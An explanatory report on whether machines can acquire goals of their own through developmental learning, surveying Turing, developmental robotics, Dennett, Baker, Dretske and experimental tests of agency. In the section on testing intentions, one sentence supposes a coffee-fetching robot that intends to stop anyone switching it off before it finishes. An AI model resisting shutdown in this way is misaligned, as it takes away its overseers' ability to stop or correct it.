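# Can an artificial system acquire goals of its own through developmental learning?

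## The question and the ideas it needs

An artificial system can get its goals in two ways. Its designers can write the goals into it, as when engineers program a robot to fetch red objects, or they can give it a few basic capacities and drives and let it develop by interacting with the world, roughly as an infant does. Manzotti, Mutti and colleagues (2012), in *A model of a middle level of cognition*, used the second approach with a small humanoid robot. They gave it only a preference for bright colour, and its program didn't mention stars. After some time in front of a brightly coloured star, the robot also began to single out black stars.

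Researchers call gradual learning of this kind developmental learning. The question is whether it can produce goals that are the machine's own, and what "own" would have to mean. We could say that the star robot has an interest nobody gave it, or that it still has only the interest in colour its makers gave it and has learned a clue to where colour tends to turn up. Two terms help distinguish these descriptions. A designed goal is one whose content the designers specified before the system began to learn. An acquired goal is one whose content they did not specify and which arose from the system's history. An acquired goal may still not be the system's own, just as people acquire goals from advertising or a domineering parent that they would hesitate to call their own.

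### Lovelace's objection and the child machine

The best-known doubt about machines of this sort dates from the 1840s, when the mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage had designed. She wrote that the engine could not originate anything: "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." Applied to goals, the objection is that any goal a machine has is one that somebody ordered it to have.

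Turing (1950), who had worked out the theory of general-purpose computing machines, gave several replies, some stronger than others. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had described the machines she knew about, which leaves open what other machines might do. He also argued that if some digital machine can originate things, the Analytical Engine could mimic it, given enough storage and speed and the right program, because the Engine was a universal computer. If this argument works, the objection cannot rest on the kind of device Babbage designed. However, the argument does not establish that any machine can originate anything.

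Turing also took up a variant of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He wrote that machines frequently surprised him, and that people deny this because they assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. He did not expect this reply to silence his critics, and it should not do so where goals are concerned, because a chess program can surprise its programmers with a move while pursuing the win they programmed it to pursue. In *Machine Intentions*, Berkich (2018) describes a modern version of the objection that allows for surprising behaviour. Its proponents argue that the design specification completely determines a machine's purpose, so the machine's agency derives from the designer's. Berkich does not accept their case as it stands, because he thinks they require too much of an intention and understand programming too narrowly.

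Turing's more interesting reply was to propose writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He estimated that about sixty people would need some fifty years to write a program that imitates an adult mind, and he wanted a quicker method. He observed that an adult mind is the product of its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster because someone who can trace a weakness to its cause can often think of a change that will fix it.

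The education was to include rewards and punishments. The machine would be built so that events shortly before a punishment signal became less likely to recur, and events that led up to a reward signal became more likely to recur. Turing pointed out that these definitions do not presuppose any feelings in the machine. He also saw that a pupil taught only through these signals receives no more information than the number of rewards and punishments the teacher gives, so he added a channel for orders in a symbolic language. When the teacher enters "Do your homework now", the machine already has a stored fact that everything the teacher says is true, and it is built to start the homework as a result.

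That example answers Lovelace only in part, because the order still comes from somebody, even if not from the programmer. Turing allowed that the machine might produce some imperatives itself by generalising from experience, such as a rule against using a slower method when a faster one is available. But that rule affects how the machine reaches an end and leaves the end unchanged. He answers her objection better when he writes that the teacher of a learning machine will often know very little about what is going on inside it. Lovelace's phrase was "whatever we know how to order", and such a teacher does not know in any detail what their orders have produced in the machine.

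Turing then dealt with a puzzle. A machine's rules of operation should describe completely how it will react, whatever happens to it. If they do, they hold for all time, and it is hard to see how learning could change them. His answer was that they do hold for all time, and that learning changes a different and humbler set of rules which claim only a passing validity. In modern notation, let *w* stand for everything in the machine that learning can alter, *s* for what its sensors register and *r* for the reward signal. Then

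action at time *t* = *f*(*w*ₜ, *s*ₜ)

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *g*(*w*ₜ, *s*ₜ, *r*ₜ)

The functions *f* and *g* never change, but the contents of *w* may change so much that after a year the machine behaves nothing like it did on the first day. Turing compared this to the Constitution of the United States without explaining the comparison. Presumably he meant that the Constitution sets out how Congress makes and repeals laws, while the laws themselves change.

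Applied to goals, this answer turns the puzzle into a question about where in the system a goal is located. In the star robot, the measure of colour is in the fixed part, where the designers put it, and whatever now singles out stars is in *w*. A sceptic can reply that the designers also wrote *g*, and so are responsible for anything that *g* puts in *w*. Turing's distinction does not settle that dispute, but it shows that "the rules are fixed" and "the goals are fixed" are separate claims.

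### Intentionality, goals and rewards

In philosophy, intentionality is the property of being about something. The belief that the keys are in the drawer is about the keys, and a desire for coffee is about coffee. The word doesn't refer specifically to doing things on purpose. Philosophers also distinguish original intentionality, which a system has in its own right, from derived intentionality, which a road sign has because people use it as a sign.

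An intention is a narrower thing, a commitment to a course of action that guides planning and conduct. Someone who intends to catch the early train sets an alarm and turns down a late dinner, while someone who would merely like to catch it may do neither. Philosophers disagree about what this commitment consists of. Hector-Neri Castañeda held that to intend an action is to think "I shall do it" and to endorse the thought. Donald Davidson required only that a favourable attitude towards some result, and a belief that the action will bring it about, cause the action in the right way. Berkich argues that the choice between these accounts matters for machines, because Castañeda's requires a thinker with a concept of itself and Davidson's arguably does not.

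A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake, while a subgoal is one it pursues only as a means to something else. Berkich quotes an example from the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker in which a dog digs in a certain spot because it wants a bone buried there. The bone is the final goal and the hole is a subgoal. One can tell them apart by removing the reason for digging. If someone drops the bone at the dog's feet, a dog that was digging only for the bone will stop. Whether something is a final goal or a subgoal depends on its role for a particular agent, so money can be a subgoal for one person and a final goal for a miser.

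In most developmental systems, goals start from an innate value signal, a built-in measure of how good the present state is. In the star robot, it is a single number, the average colour saturation of the camera image. Pain and the taste of sugar play a similar role in people. Lungarella, Metta and colleagues (2003), in *Developmental robotics*, describe the brain's equivalent as small groups of neurons, connected to large parts of the brain, which signal that an event is new, painful or rewarding and so affect how strongly other connections change. They note that this kind of value can be innate or acquired. A value signal rates the system's current situation but doesn't specify what the system should try to bring about, so it is not yet a goal.

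Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries an action, receives a number that scores the outcome, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring actions more likely. It also occasionally tries something different in case there is a better option. The rule that assigns the scores is called the reward function. For the fetching robot, it might give 1 for every red object in the basket, minus 1 for a collision and 0 for everything else. Over many trials, the program tends towards the behaviour that earns the highest total. A person can also supply the scores. *Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals*, by Weng, McClelland and colleagues, describes a robot named SAIL that explored by itself while a person pressed a "good" or "bad" button. The reward function shapes what the system learns, but the system need not represent it or aim at it, just as a child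 who learned table manners through praise may go on using a fork when nobody is there to praise her.

### Four ways to acquire a goal

People use "acquired a goal" to describe quite different things. This report distinguishes four of them, using its own classification rather than a standard one from the literature.

The most modest is a *new means*. A commuter finds a path through the park that saves five minutes. Her goal is still to get to work, and only the method has changed. A *new subgoal* adds something else to aim at. A man who wants to be a nurse discovers that the course requires chemistry, so he sets out to pass chemistry, and he may then look for means to that, such as a tutor or a quieter place to study. If the course stops requiring chemistry, he gives up that subgoal.

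A *new final goal* persists after the original reason for pursuing it has gone. Suppose someone takes up running to lose weight. Ten years later she no longer worries about her weight but still runs, and she would continue even if a doctor told her that running made no difference to it. Running began as a subgoal and became independent of the goal it served. Not every final goal has to start as a subgoal, but this kind of persistence is evidence of a final goal.

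Finally, a person can acquire a *new standard for adopting goals*. A young man takes up whatever his friends admire, first a band and then a start-up. After his daughter is born, he starts asking whether each new project would leave him time with her, and he turns several down. Even if he has no new project, he now judges projects differently, which changes the range of goals he is likely to have in five years.

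Machines routinely acquire new means, which is the purpose of reinforcement learning with a fixed reward function. New subgoals are not much harder to accept, because they only serve a goal the machine already has. The dispute is about new final goals and new standards. Manzotti and colleagues make a similar distinction between learning how to achieve goals and learning what goals to pursue. They write that most mammals do both, and they present their robot as an example of the second. The robot's interest in stars would count as a new final goal in the sense used here only if it did not depend entirely on stars predicting colour.

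### Developmental robotics

A research field formed around Turing's proposal about fifty years later. In April 2000 Michigan State University hosted a Workshop on Development and Learning, funded by the US National Science Foundation and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. That October, Weng, McClelland and colleagues (2000), in *Computational Autonomous Mental Development*, asked the two agencies for a new initiative. The same group of computer scientists, neuroscientists and psychologists set out the programme in *Science* in January 2001.

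The *Science* article contrasts two ways of making a robot. In the traditional way, an engineer starts with a task that the engineer understands and the machine does not, designs a representation for it, and writes a program. Even if the program learns, it only tunes the representation the engineer chose. In the developmental way, the engineer designs a body for a certain kind of environment and a program for development in general, then switches the robot on and leaves people to raise it. The engineer cannot program the robot for a particular task because nobody yet knows what its tasks will be. The robot has to learn skills in order, since it cannot learn to write until it has learned to hold a pen.

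Lungarella and colleagues trace developmental robotics to a rejection of the view that the mind is a computer program and the body its output device. They found that the field included both engineers who wanted more adaptable and autonomous robots and child development researchers who wanted to test their theories. These researchers can build a defect into a robot and observe the effects without ethical difficulty. Lungarella and colleagues declined to judge individual projects because the field was still in its infancy.

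Researchers differed in how much independence they hoped to give their robots. Weng and colleagues wanted robots able to do any job that people can teach them, and the SAIL robot fits that description. Its minder, rather than its designers, decided what the "good" button would reward, so the content of the lesson came from a teacher. Blank, Kumar and colleagues (2005), in *Bringing up robot*, hoped to free the robot from prespecified goals altogether. Motivations generated inside the system would drive its development, and it would find "protogoals", places that its own model of motivation marked as interesting. They acknowledged that the motivational mechanism was still incomplete, and their first experiments used set tasks and a teacher.

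Manzotti (2005), in *From behaviour-based to motivation-based robots*, reported an experiment in which a robot developed a new motivation by interacting with its environment. Franchi, Mutti and Gini (2016), who continued that work in *From learning to new goal generation in a bioinspired robotic setup*, stated the ambition most directly. They wrote that developmental robotics aims at a robot that can develop "new motivations that were not present at design time". A robot that only found a better way to satisfy its old motivations would not meet that description. Earlier "behaviour-based" robots adapted their behaviour to their surroundings but kept the objectives their programmers had coded.

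## What it takes to have a goal at all

A robot can develop new goals only if it can have goals at all. People use the word "goal" for at least four different things, and some are so common in nature that having one is unremarkable.

A ball dropped into a bowl rolls until it comes to rest at the bottom. Resting there is its *end state*, the condition in which a process finishes. No part of the ball or the bowl registers how far the ball still has to go. The ball can look persistent because it rolls back when someone pushes it up the side, but a ridge glued halfway down would hold it there indefinitely.

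A thermostat has a *set point*, the temperature chosen on its dial, and it turns on the heating whenever its sensor reads below that temperature. Turning the dial from 18 degrees to 21 changes the temperature the room reaches but leaves the sensor and the heater unchanged. So the thermostat, unlike the bowl, has a part that represents the temperature to be reached. However, it cannot compare ways of reaching that temperature, so if the heater breaks, it keeps closing the same switch.

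A typical chess program works out which positions could follow from each legal move, scores them for how promising they are, and plays the move that leads to the best of them. Winning is then a *represented outcome that guides choice*. The program evaluates positions that have not occurred, and most of which never will, whereas a thermostat responds only to the present temperature.

An *intention* adds commitment to a course of action. Berkich suggests that the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity came close to having crude intentions. Mission control told a rover where to go, and the rover built a map, compared possible routes by their obstacles and slopes, and drove along one. Whether a rover intends to follow its route depends on what an intention is and on whether a machine has beliefs and desires for an intention to draw on.

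### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached beliefs and desires through the ways we predict behavior. We can predict what an alarm clock will do from the laws of physics, or more easily from what it is designed for. With a person, we usually assume that she is rational and has certain beliefs and desires, and we expect her to do whatever would satisfy the desires if the beliefs were true. Dennett called this the intentional stance, and it works on chess programs too. A player who leaves her queen undefended expects the program to take it, without knowing anything about its code, because she treats the program as wanting to win.

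*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) reports Dennett's view that anything whose behavior is "usefully and voluminously predictable" when we attribute beliefs and desires to it is by definition an intentional system, and so really has those beliefs and desires.

The obvious objection is that this account attributes goals to too many things. Dennett was willing to adopt the intentional stance towards a thermostat. On that description, the thermostat closes its switch because it wants the room to be at 65 degrees Fahrenheit and thinks the room is colder. We could go further and predict a lectern's behaviour perfectly by attributing to it the belief that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and a strong desire to stay there.

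Dennett replied that we learn nothing by attributing a desire to the lectern, since we already expected it to stay put. With people, the stance lets us make predictions that we could hardly make otherwise. He imagined a Martian who can calculate the motion of every particle, and an Earthling who overhears a woman on the telephone. Her husband is bringing his boss home for dinner, and she asks him to buy wine on the way. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle of wine. The Martian can predict this too, but only through an enormous calculation. If a closed road made the husband take another route, the Martian would have to redo the calculation, while the Earthling's prediction would still hold. In a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett concludes that some patterns in human affairs persist despite physical disturbances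 of this kind, and that we describe these patterns when we talk of beliefs and desires.

This is a good answer to the lectern objection, but it makes Dennett's position less clear. *The Intentional Stance* (2014), a post on a philosophy blog, argues that he tries to hold two conflicting claims, that being an intentional system is just being open to this treatment and that objective facts determine when the treatment is justified. List avoids the problem by giving up the first claim. He treats successful prediction as evidence that a system has goals, but not as what makes it an agent, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but doesn't give them the ability.

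*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a condition for having a goal that would exclude the thermostat: the goal must unite behaviours that no single mechanism explains. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs, and no single chemical or mechanical explanation covers just those behaviours. All that unites them is that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. A thermostat fails this condition because one mechanism explains every movement of its switch. A chess program has a better claim, since it may attack, defend or give up a piece in pursuit of the same win.

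Assuming that a system has a goal can help us predict its behavior but mislead us about what is inside it. For example, a game-playing program might be unable to look ahead and instead store a good reply to every position it is likely to meet. Its opponents could still predict its moves well by assuming that it wants to win, although it never represents a win or compares one move with another.

### Intention as commitment

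An intention differs from a desire in more than strength. In the 1980s the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that intentions are parts of plans, and that they settle questions so that a person can move on to the next one. Someone can rationally want to go to a concert tonight and also want to stay at home with a book, but it is irrational for her to intend to do both if she knows that she can't.

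Once someone has decided to go to a concert, she has to find out how to get a ticket, and she can turn down whatever clashes with it without weighing up the whole evening again. She doesn't reconsider the decision every ten minutes, although she would if she heard the singer was ill. Bratman thought people need intentions because they have limited time to think and have to coordinate with other people and with their own later selves.

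On Bratman's account, much depends on how a rover uses its route. If it recalculates the best path after every metre and keeps nothing from the previous calculation, it is committed to nothing beyond its next movement. If it keeps the route, chooses each turn to fit, ignores detours that would take it elsewhere, and replans only when something blocks the way, it has a fair counterpart of what Bratman described. Engineers know how to build such a rover. A critic can still object that a stored route is only a data structure, and that a plan belongs to an agent only if the agent can think of it as its own. Lynne Rudder Baker based an argument on a requirement of this kind.

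### Baker's argument that computers cannot act

Baker published "Why Computers Can't Act" in 1981. Berkich sets out the core of her argument in three premises, which he strengthens slightly because she wanted to show that machines could never act, and not just that existing ones don't:

1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. Forming intentions requires an irreducible first-person perspective.
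3. Machines necessarily lack an irreducible first-person perspective.

It follows that machines cannot be agents. Baker regarded the first premise as close to self-evident. The second rests on Castañeda's account of intention, which involves the thought "I shall do it". No other term can replace the word "I" in that thought. In the Greek story, Oedipus demands that the killer of Laius be found, without realising that he is the killer. He could learn any number of facts about "the killer of Laius" and still not think "I did it". Baker also held that a being that can refer to itself in this way can recognise its thoughts as its own, and so is self-conscious.

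To support the third premise, Baker argued that a computer only applies rules to separate pieces of input. The information it receives is third-person, the sort that could appear in a file about somebody, and she held that no amount of it forces the conclusion "that's me". She concluded that because a computer cannot intend anything, it cannot lie, make a promise, be malicious or ever have a will of its own.

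If Baker is right, no amount of developmental learning will give a robot an intention. But her argument does not apply to more modest kinds of goal. A chess program could still choose moves by the outcomes it represents, whether or not we call that acting.

Berkich replies by attacking the second premise. He uses Davidson's account, which requires only a favourable attitude and a belief that cause the action in the right way. He does not argue that machines are conscious, and he thinks it would be daft for a roboticist to claim at present that there is something it is like to be her robot.

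The phrase "in the right way" is meant to exclude luck. Suppose Smith wants to go to London, England, and boards a plane marked "London" that is bound for London, Ontario. A hijacker diverts it to England. Smith's desire and belief caused him to board, but he ended up where he wanted to be by accident.

Davidson's conditions don't mention the thought "I shall do it". Baker could answer that they implicitly require it, because Smith has to believe that *he himself* will reach London by boarding. Berkich replies that the belief only has to be about the one who holds it, which requires a representation of oneself but not self-consciousness. He adds that the stricter requirement would be too much even for people, since a caveman who had to think "I shall climb this tree to avoid the tiger" before climbing would lose valuable seconds and probably die.

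The caveman is less of a problem for Baker than Berkich suggests. Castañeda's account, as Berkich quotes it, concerns a disposition to think "I shall do it", and having a disposition takes no time. The point about self-representation is stronger but incomplete. Oedipus has beliefs about a man who is himself, but they don't guide him as they should because he hasn't made the connection. A rover would be in the same position if it stored the fact that "rover 2" was near a cliff and nothing linked that fact to its own wheels. In a working rover, the rover's marker on its map is tied to its own sensors and motors, so it never has to discover which vehicle it is.

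Berkich also argues that Baker's picture of programming is too narrow. He compares it to a wind-up toy car that follows a route cut as notches into a plastic disk, so whoever cuts the disk fixes the route. But a machine can have sensors, learn by trial and error, be produced by random variation and selection, or write new programs for itself. Such a machine is like a toy car that can cut its own notches when it meets an obstacle. These examples refute the idea that a machine has only the information its programmer supplied. They are weaker objections to Baker's claim that applying rules to input can never yield a first-person perspective, because a learning machine still applies rules to input, as Turing accepted.

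Baker later accepted that simpler beings can be agents. In her view, only persons have a *robust* first-person perspective, which includes a concept of oneself, but infants and many animals have a *rudimentary* one. A dog that digs for its bone automatically reasons from its own position, without needing a concept of itself. Baker called this minimal agency, and distinguished it from the rational agency of beings that reflect and the moral agency of beings that are responsible for what they do. She also came to think that being an artefact is not in itself a defect, and that the distinction between artefacts and natural objects is fading. One of her examples was rats that people steer through implanted electrodes.

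If a dog can be a minimal agent, it is hard to see why a rover could not be one too, unless it lacks beliefs and desires altogether. Berkich's reply requires machines to have real beliefs and favourable attitudes, but he admits that it would take further argument to show that computation can supply them. Davidson's work would be awkward support for this reply, because Davidson denied that even animals have beliefs. Berkich also points out that Baker never explained how a being with a rudimentary perspective acquires a robust one. Children do this as they grow up, but until someone can explain how, we don't know whether a developing machine could do it too.

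### Testing for goals by intervention

Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, cites Elizabeth Anscombe's view that an action is intentional if we can ask the agent "Why?" in a certain sense and the answer gives the agent's reasons. Most machines cannot answer, and those that can may be wrong about their reasons. Researchers have therefore looked for a way to identify a system's reasons by experiment.

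*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. It gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock would not change if the pipe were wider, so stopping the water is not its goal. A chess program that relies on stored replies fails the same test. If the rules changed so that the first player to lose all their pieces won, it would keep giving the old replies, while a program that looks ahead would play differently once someone gave it the new rules.

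Kenton and colleagues illustrate the method with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and slides to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese either by keeping its footing when the cheese is on the right or by slipping when the cheese is on the left:

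chance of cheese if it chooses right = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

If it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Choosing right instead raises the chance by (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1), or 0.40.

A mouse that always goes right therefore does well, but it might be acting out of habit. To find out, the experimenter changes the ice so that *p* = 0.25 and the mouse usually slides the opposite way from the one it chose. The cheese has not moved, but the advantage of choosing right is now −0.40. A mouse that goes right to get the cheese will switch to going left after enough trials to learn about the new ice, whereas a mouse acting out of habit will keep going right and find the cheese 30 per cent of the time instead of 70.

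A thermostat fails this test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. The designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They say the same of most programs trained by reinforcement learning. Once training has stopped, the program usually cannot adapt to a change in what its actions do, although training would have produced a different program if the change had been present then. Whether this makes the goal the designer's is a separate dispute. A robot that keeps learning throughout its life has a better claim to being an agent by itself, because the process that adapts is part of the robot.

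Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, use a related idea to identify intentions. They suppose that the outcome is certain anyway, rather than changing what an action leads to. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she wouldn't bother if they were going to grow regardless. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if the money were coming anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

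The definition also covers subgoals. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans and to stop anyone from switching it off before it finishes, because it could skip either step if someone else did it. Bratman likewise argued that people who intend an end must intend the means they think necessary.

Luck needs separate treatment, as it did with Smith. Ward and colleagues' full definition applies the guarantee only in the circumstances that give the agent its reason to act. For the mouse, guaranteeing the cheese when it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right is enough to make going left as good as going right. The mouse therefore intends to get the cheese by going right and finding it there. In 2.5 per cent of trials, it chooses right but slides left and lands on the cheese by chance, so it does not get the cheese intentionally.

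An agent's intentions depend on its beliefs, and nobody can observe a machine's beliefs directly. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural test, in which they guarantee an outcome and see whether the system acts differently. They apply it to programs that other researchers trained on CoinRun, a video game where the player must reach a coin. In ordinary training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of a program trained this way, it carried on to the end, so it had not intended to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many different places changed course, and its behaviour fitted the intention of getting the coin.

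The behavioural version is easy to satisfy. In the CoinRun case, a changed response to a moved coin counts as a changed policy, even though the program had stopped learning. By that standard a thermostat also has an intention, because it leaves the heating off if a stove keeps the room warm. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a very broad range of systems. They prove that it agrees with the version based on beliefs only for an agent that makes the best choice under every change and never switches without a gain. When they applied it to the language model GPT-4, they could not tell in one case whether a change in the prompt had altered the model's goal or its understanding of the situation.

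Richens and Everitt (2024) provide a different kind of evidence in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They simulated doctors who change their treatments when the pattern of disease in a population changes. The researchers could work out how the diseases were related and how common they were from the changes in treatment alone, even when the doctors often chose badly. So if a system adapts well to many different changes, its behaviour carries a good deal of information about what causes what. That makes it more reasonable to say that the system represents outcomes, which is what distinguishes the chess program from the thermostat.

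List would vary the system's internal state as well. He says a mental state controls an action if the agent would not have acted without that state and would still have acted with it in similar circumstances. In this sense, a committee member's intention to vote yes controls the raising of her arm. We cannot remove her intention and rerun the meeting, but engineers can sometimes do the equivalent with a machine.

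More recent proposals treat having goals as a matter of degree. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, holds that a system has agency to the extent that it adapts robustly, across a range of general environments, to achieve coherent goals. A program that plays only chess or Go may adapt very well within its game but have little agency in this sense. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose that evaluators rate a system from 0 to 4 on each of five qualities (purpose, foresight, self-initiated action, persistence over time, and coherence) and average the ratings to place it on one of five levels. They note that the score still needs validation. Averaging is a weakness, because a system that never initiated anything could score 4 on the other four qualities, average 3.2 and reach the second-highest level. A high score also would not show which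 outcome the system was pursuing.

For a machine that develops, the most useful experiment separates final goals from subgoals, and Kenton and colleagues describe one in which a mouse moves over ice to find cheese on its left or right. If the experimenter sets *q* to 0.5, the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, so going right has no advantage, whatever the ice is like. A mouse that valued the right-hand square only for its cheese will then stop adjusting to changes in the ice. If the mouse keeps adjusting to end up on the right, it values that square for its own sake. Continued adjustment also rules out habit, because a mouse that went right from habit would not adjust to the ice at all. An experimenter could run the test on a young robot and again a year later, and a change in the result would be evidence of a new final goal.

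Kenton and colleagues warn that the answer depends on which variables the experimenter includes in the model. If the cheese is left out, the analysis will identify the mouse's position as what the mouse values. Similarly, someone who studied the star robot and left out colour could conclude that it sought stars for their own sake.

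## Whether a machine's goals can mean something in their own right

Suppose a robot passes every behavioural test for having a goal. It goes where the cheese is, changes course when the ice changes, and stays put when someone else brings the cheese. A sceptic can still say that nothing in the robot is about cheese, and that only the people watching it are thinking about cheese.

If the sceptic is right that a robot's makers or users determine what its states are about, the robot has no goal in its own right. Goals differ according to the outcomes they are about, as wanting cheese differs from wanting warmth. So in determining what the robot's states are about, its makers or users also determine which goal it has, and that goal comes from them.

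### Borrowed meaning

The sentence "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" is about Napoleon because people with beliefs about Napoleon use it to talk about him. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, apply the same thought to machines, using an example of Haugeland's. An encyclopedia contains information only because people made it to be read. A computer that used the encyclopedia's text to answer typed questions would still be a tool, even if a naive user thought she was talking to somebody. Its aim of answering correctly would be borrowed from people, as its facts are, and so is a chess computer's aim of beating its opponent. Dennett and Haugeland call this line of thought persuasive but not really an argument.

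In his 1980 Chinese Room thought experiment, the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book. People pass him questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes of the characters, copies out the characters the rules prescribe, and passes them back. His answers look like a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that handling symbols by rules, which is all a computer does, cannot produce original intentionality. He thought brains produce it through their biology.

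Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Robot Intentionality III*, a set of course notes, describes two replies to Searle's Chinese room argument. Margaret Boden argued that the room must contain some intentionality, however rudimentary. Ned Block argued that the man is running a system that understands Chinese, though he isn't aware of it. Searle later argued that even the symbols are not in the machine. In his view, a physicist would find only physical processes in a computer, and people choose to read some of them as symbols.

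If Searle is right, developmental learning cannot give a machine goals that mean something in their own right, because a learning program only adds more rules for handling symbols. There are two ways to resist his argument. Dennett denied that even people have more than derived intentionality, while the philosopher Fred Dretske tried to explain how a physical system could have original intentionality.

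### The coin detector in Panama

Dennett's main example is the coin detector in an American drinks machine. When someone inserts a US quarter, the detector enters a physical state, which he calls Q, and the machine accepts the coin. We might say that Q means "a US quarter is here". The detector sometimes makes mistakes, because some worthless metal discs, called slugs, also put it into Q. But the same laws of physics apply to slugs and quarters, so accepting a slug is an error only because the designers, owners and users wanted a detector of quarters. Without them, we could just as well say that it detects quarters or slugs and works perfectly.

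Suppose someone now ships the machine to Panama. American mints struck the Panamanian quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines cannot tell the coins apart. The detector is unchanged and goes into the same physical state as before, but that state now means "a quarter-balboa is here", and a US quarter counts as a slug.

Dennett asks when the meaning changed. Suppose the detector has a counter that has been running for ten years in the United States. When the detector accepts its first quarter-balboa in Panama, that might be a mistake carried over from its old use. Dennett thinks this depends on how it got to Panama. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it because it could detect quarter-balboas, its first acceptance is correct, even if nobody reset the counter. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance means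 nothing, and it begins to detect quarter-balboas only when someone notices that it is useful and puts it to work.

Philosophers who believe in original intentionality can accept all this, because they regard the detector as a mere tool. They disagree with Dennett when he says the same about people. He imagines a planet with schmorses, animals that look just like horses but belong to a different species. Someone takes a man named Jones there without telling him, and Jones looks out of the window at a schmorse. He might wrongly believe that he sees a horse, or rightly believe that he sees a schmorse. Searle and others hold that one of these descriptions must be true, even if nobody can discover which. Dennett holds that we interpret Jones by the same practical rules as the detector, and that if those rules leave the question open, no deeper fact settles it.

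The conclusion, as Dennett and Haugeland put it, is that our minds' intentionality is derived in the same way as that of books and maps. On this view, if someone remembers what to buy instead of writing it down, whatever stores that information in her brain has the same status as the ink on a shopping list. Elsewhere Dennett defends this view by comparing people, as products of their genes, to a robot built to protect its sleeping owner.

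The shopping list is a weaker comparison than the coin detector because ink on paper does nothing until somebody reads it, whereas the state in the shopper's brain sends her to the right shelf without anyone reading it. Dennett could reply that the rest of her brain reads it. Even then, the state gets its role from her own workings and history, while the ink gets its role from her. Even if no intentionality is original in Searle's sense, we can still ask whether a machine's states get their roles from our purposes or from something that happened to the machine.

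### Dretske on learning

Dretske accepted Searle's point that computation alone isn't enough, and asked what else is needed. He thought we understand the mind only if we have a recipe for making one from ingredients that have no minds. A recipe for candy, he wrote, cannot list candy as an ingredient. This rules out Dennett's approach, since the people who interpret a machine already have minds.

Dretske started with a compass. According to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Robot Intentionality IV*, he held that the needle has a simple kind of original intentionality, because the Earth's magnetic field makes it point north whether or not anyone looks at it. In 1981 he set a strict standard for this kind of connection. According to *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, he held that a state represents something only if the probability of that thing, given the state, is 1.

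The trouble is that a compass can never be wrong. If someone puts a strong magnet beside it, the needle just indicates the magnet's field. Beliefs can be wrong, as when someone takes a cow in the dusk for a horse. So Dretske had to explain how a state could be *supposed* to indicate something without any person doing the supposing. His explanation has three steps, which Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates with a bird that learns to eat red pellets:

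1. A state of the system indicates something. When red pellets are in view, the bird's visual system goes into a particular state.
2. Learning recruits the state to control behaviour because of what it indicates. The bird pecks at various things, the red pellets taste good, and a connection forms between the visual state and pecking. It would not have formed if the state had gone with gravel.
3. The state thereby gains the function of indicating red pellets. If someone now throws the bird a red bead and it pecks, the state has failed to do its job, so it misrepresents the bead as a pellet.

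A thermostat also contains a sensor that indicates temperature and controls behaviour. But an engineer connected the sensor to the heater because the engineer knew what it indicated, so Dretske called its function an assigned function. The link between the bird's state and the pellets changed the bird's brain through the bird's own experience, without anyone needing to know anything about pellets, so Dretske held that the resulting function belongs to the bird.

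Learning also gave Dretske an answer to the worry that what a belief is about makes no difference to what we do. A vending machine responds to a coin's size and weight, not its value, and beliefs might likewise move our muscles through their chemistry alone. Dretske could reply that the bird's visual state causes pecking today because it occurred when red pellets were present in the past, so what the state is about helps explain what the bird does.

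Dretske gives developmental learning the role that Searle denied it. He wrote to Dennett that an artefact could in principle acquire original intentionality but could not be created with it. Yet in a 1993 article he argued that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because intelligence has to come from learning and nothing artificial comes from learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had discussed learning in neural networks in 1988. The article is compatible with what Dretske wrote to Dennett if "artificial" refers only to what the builder put in.

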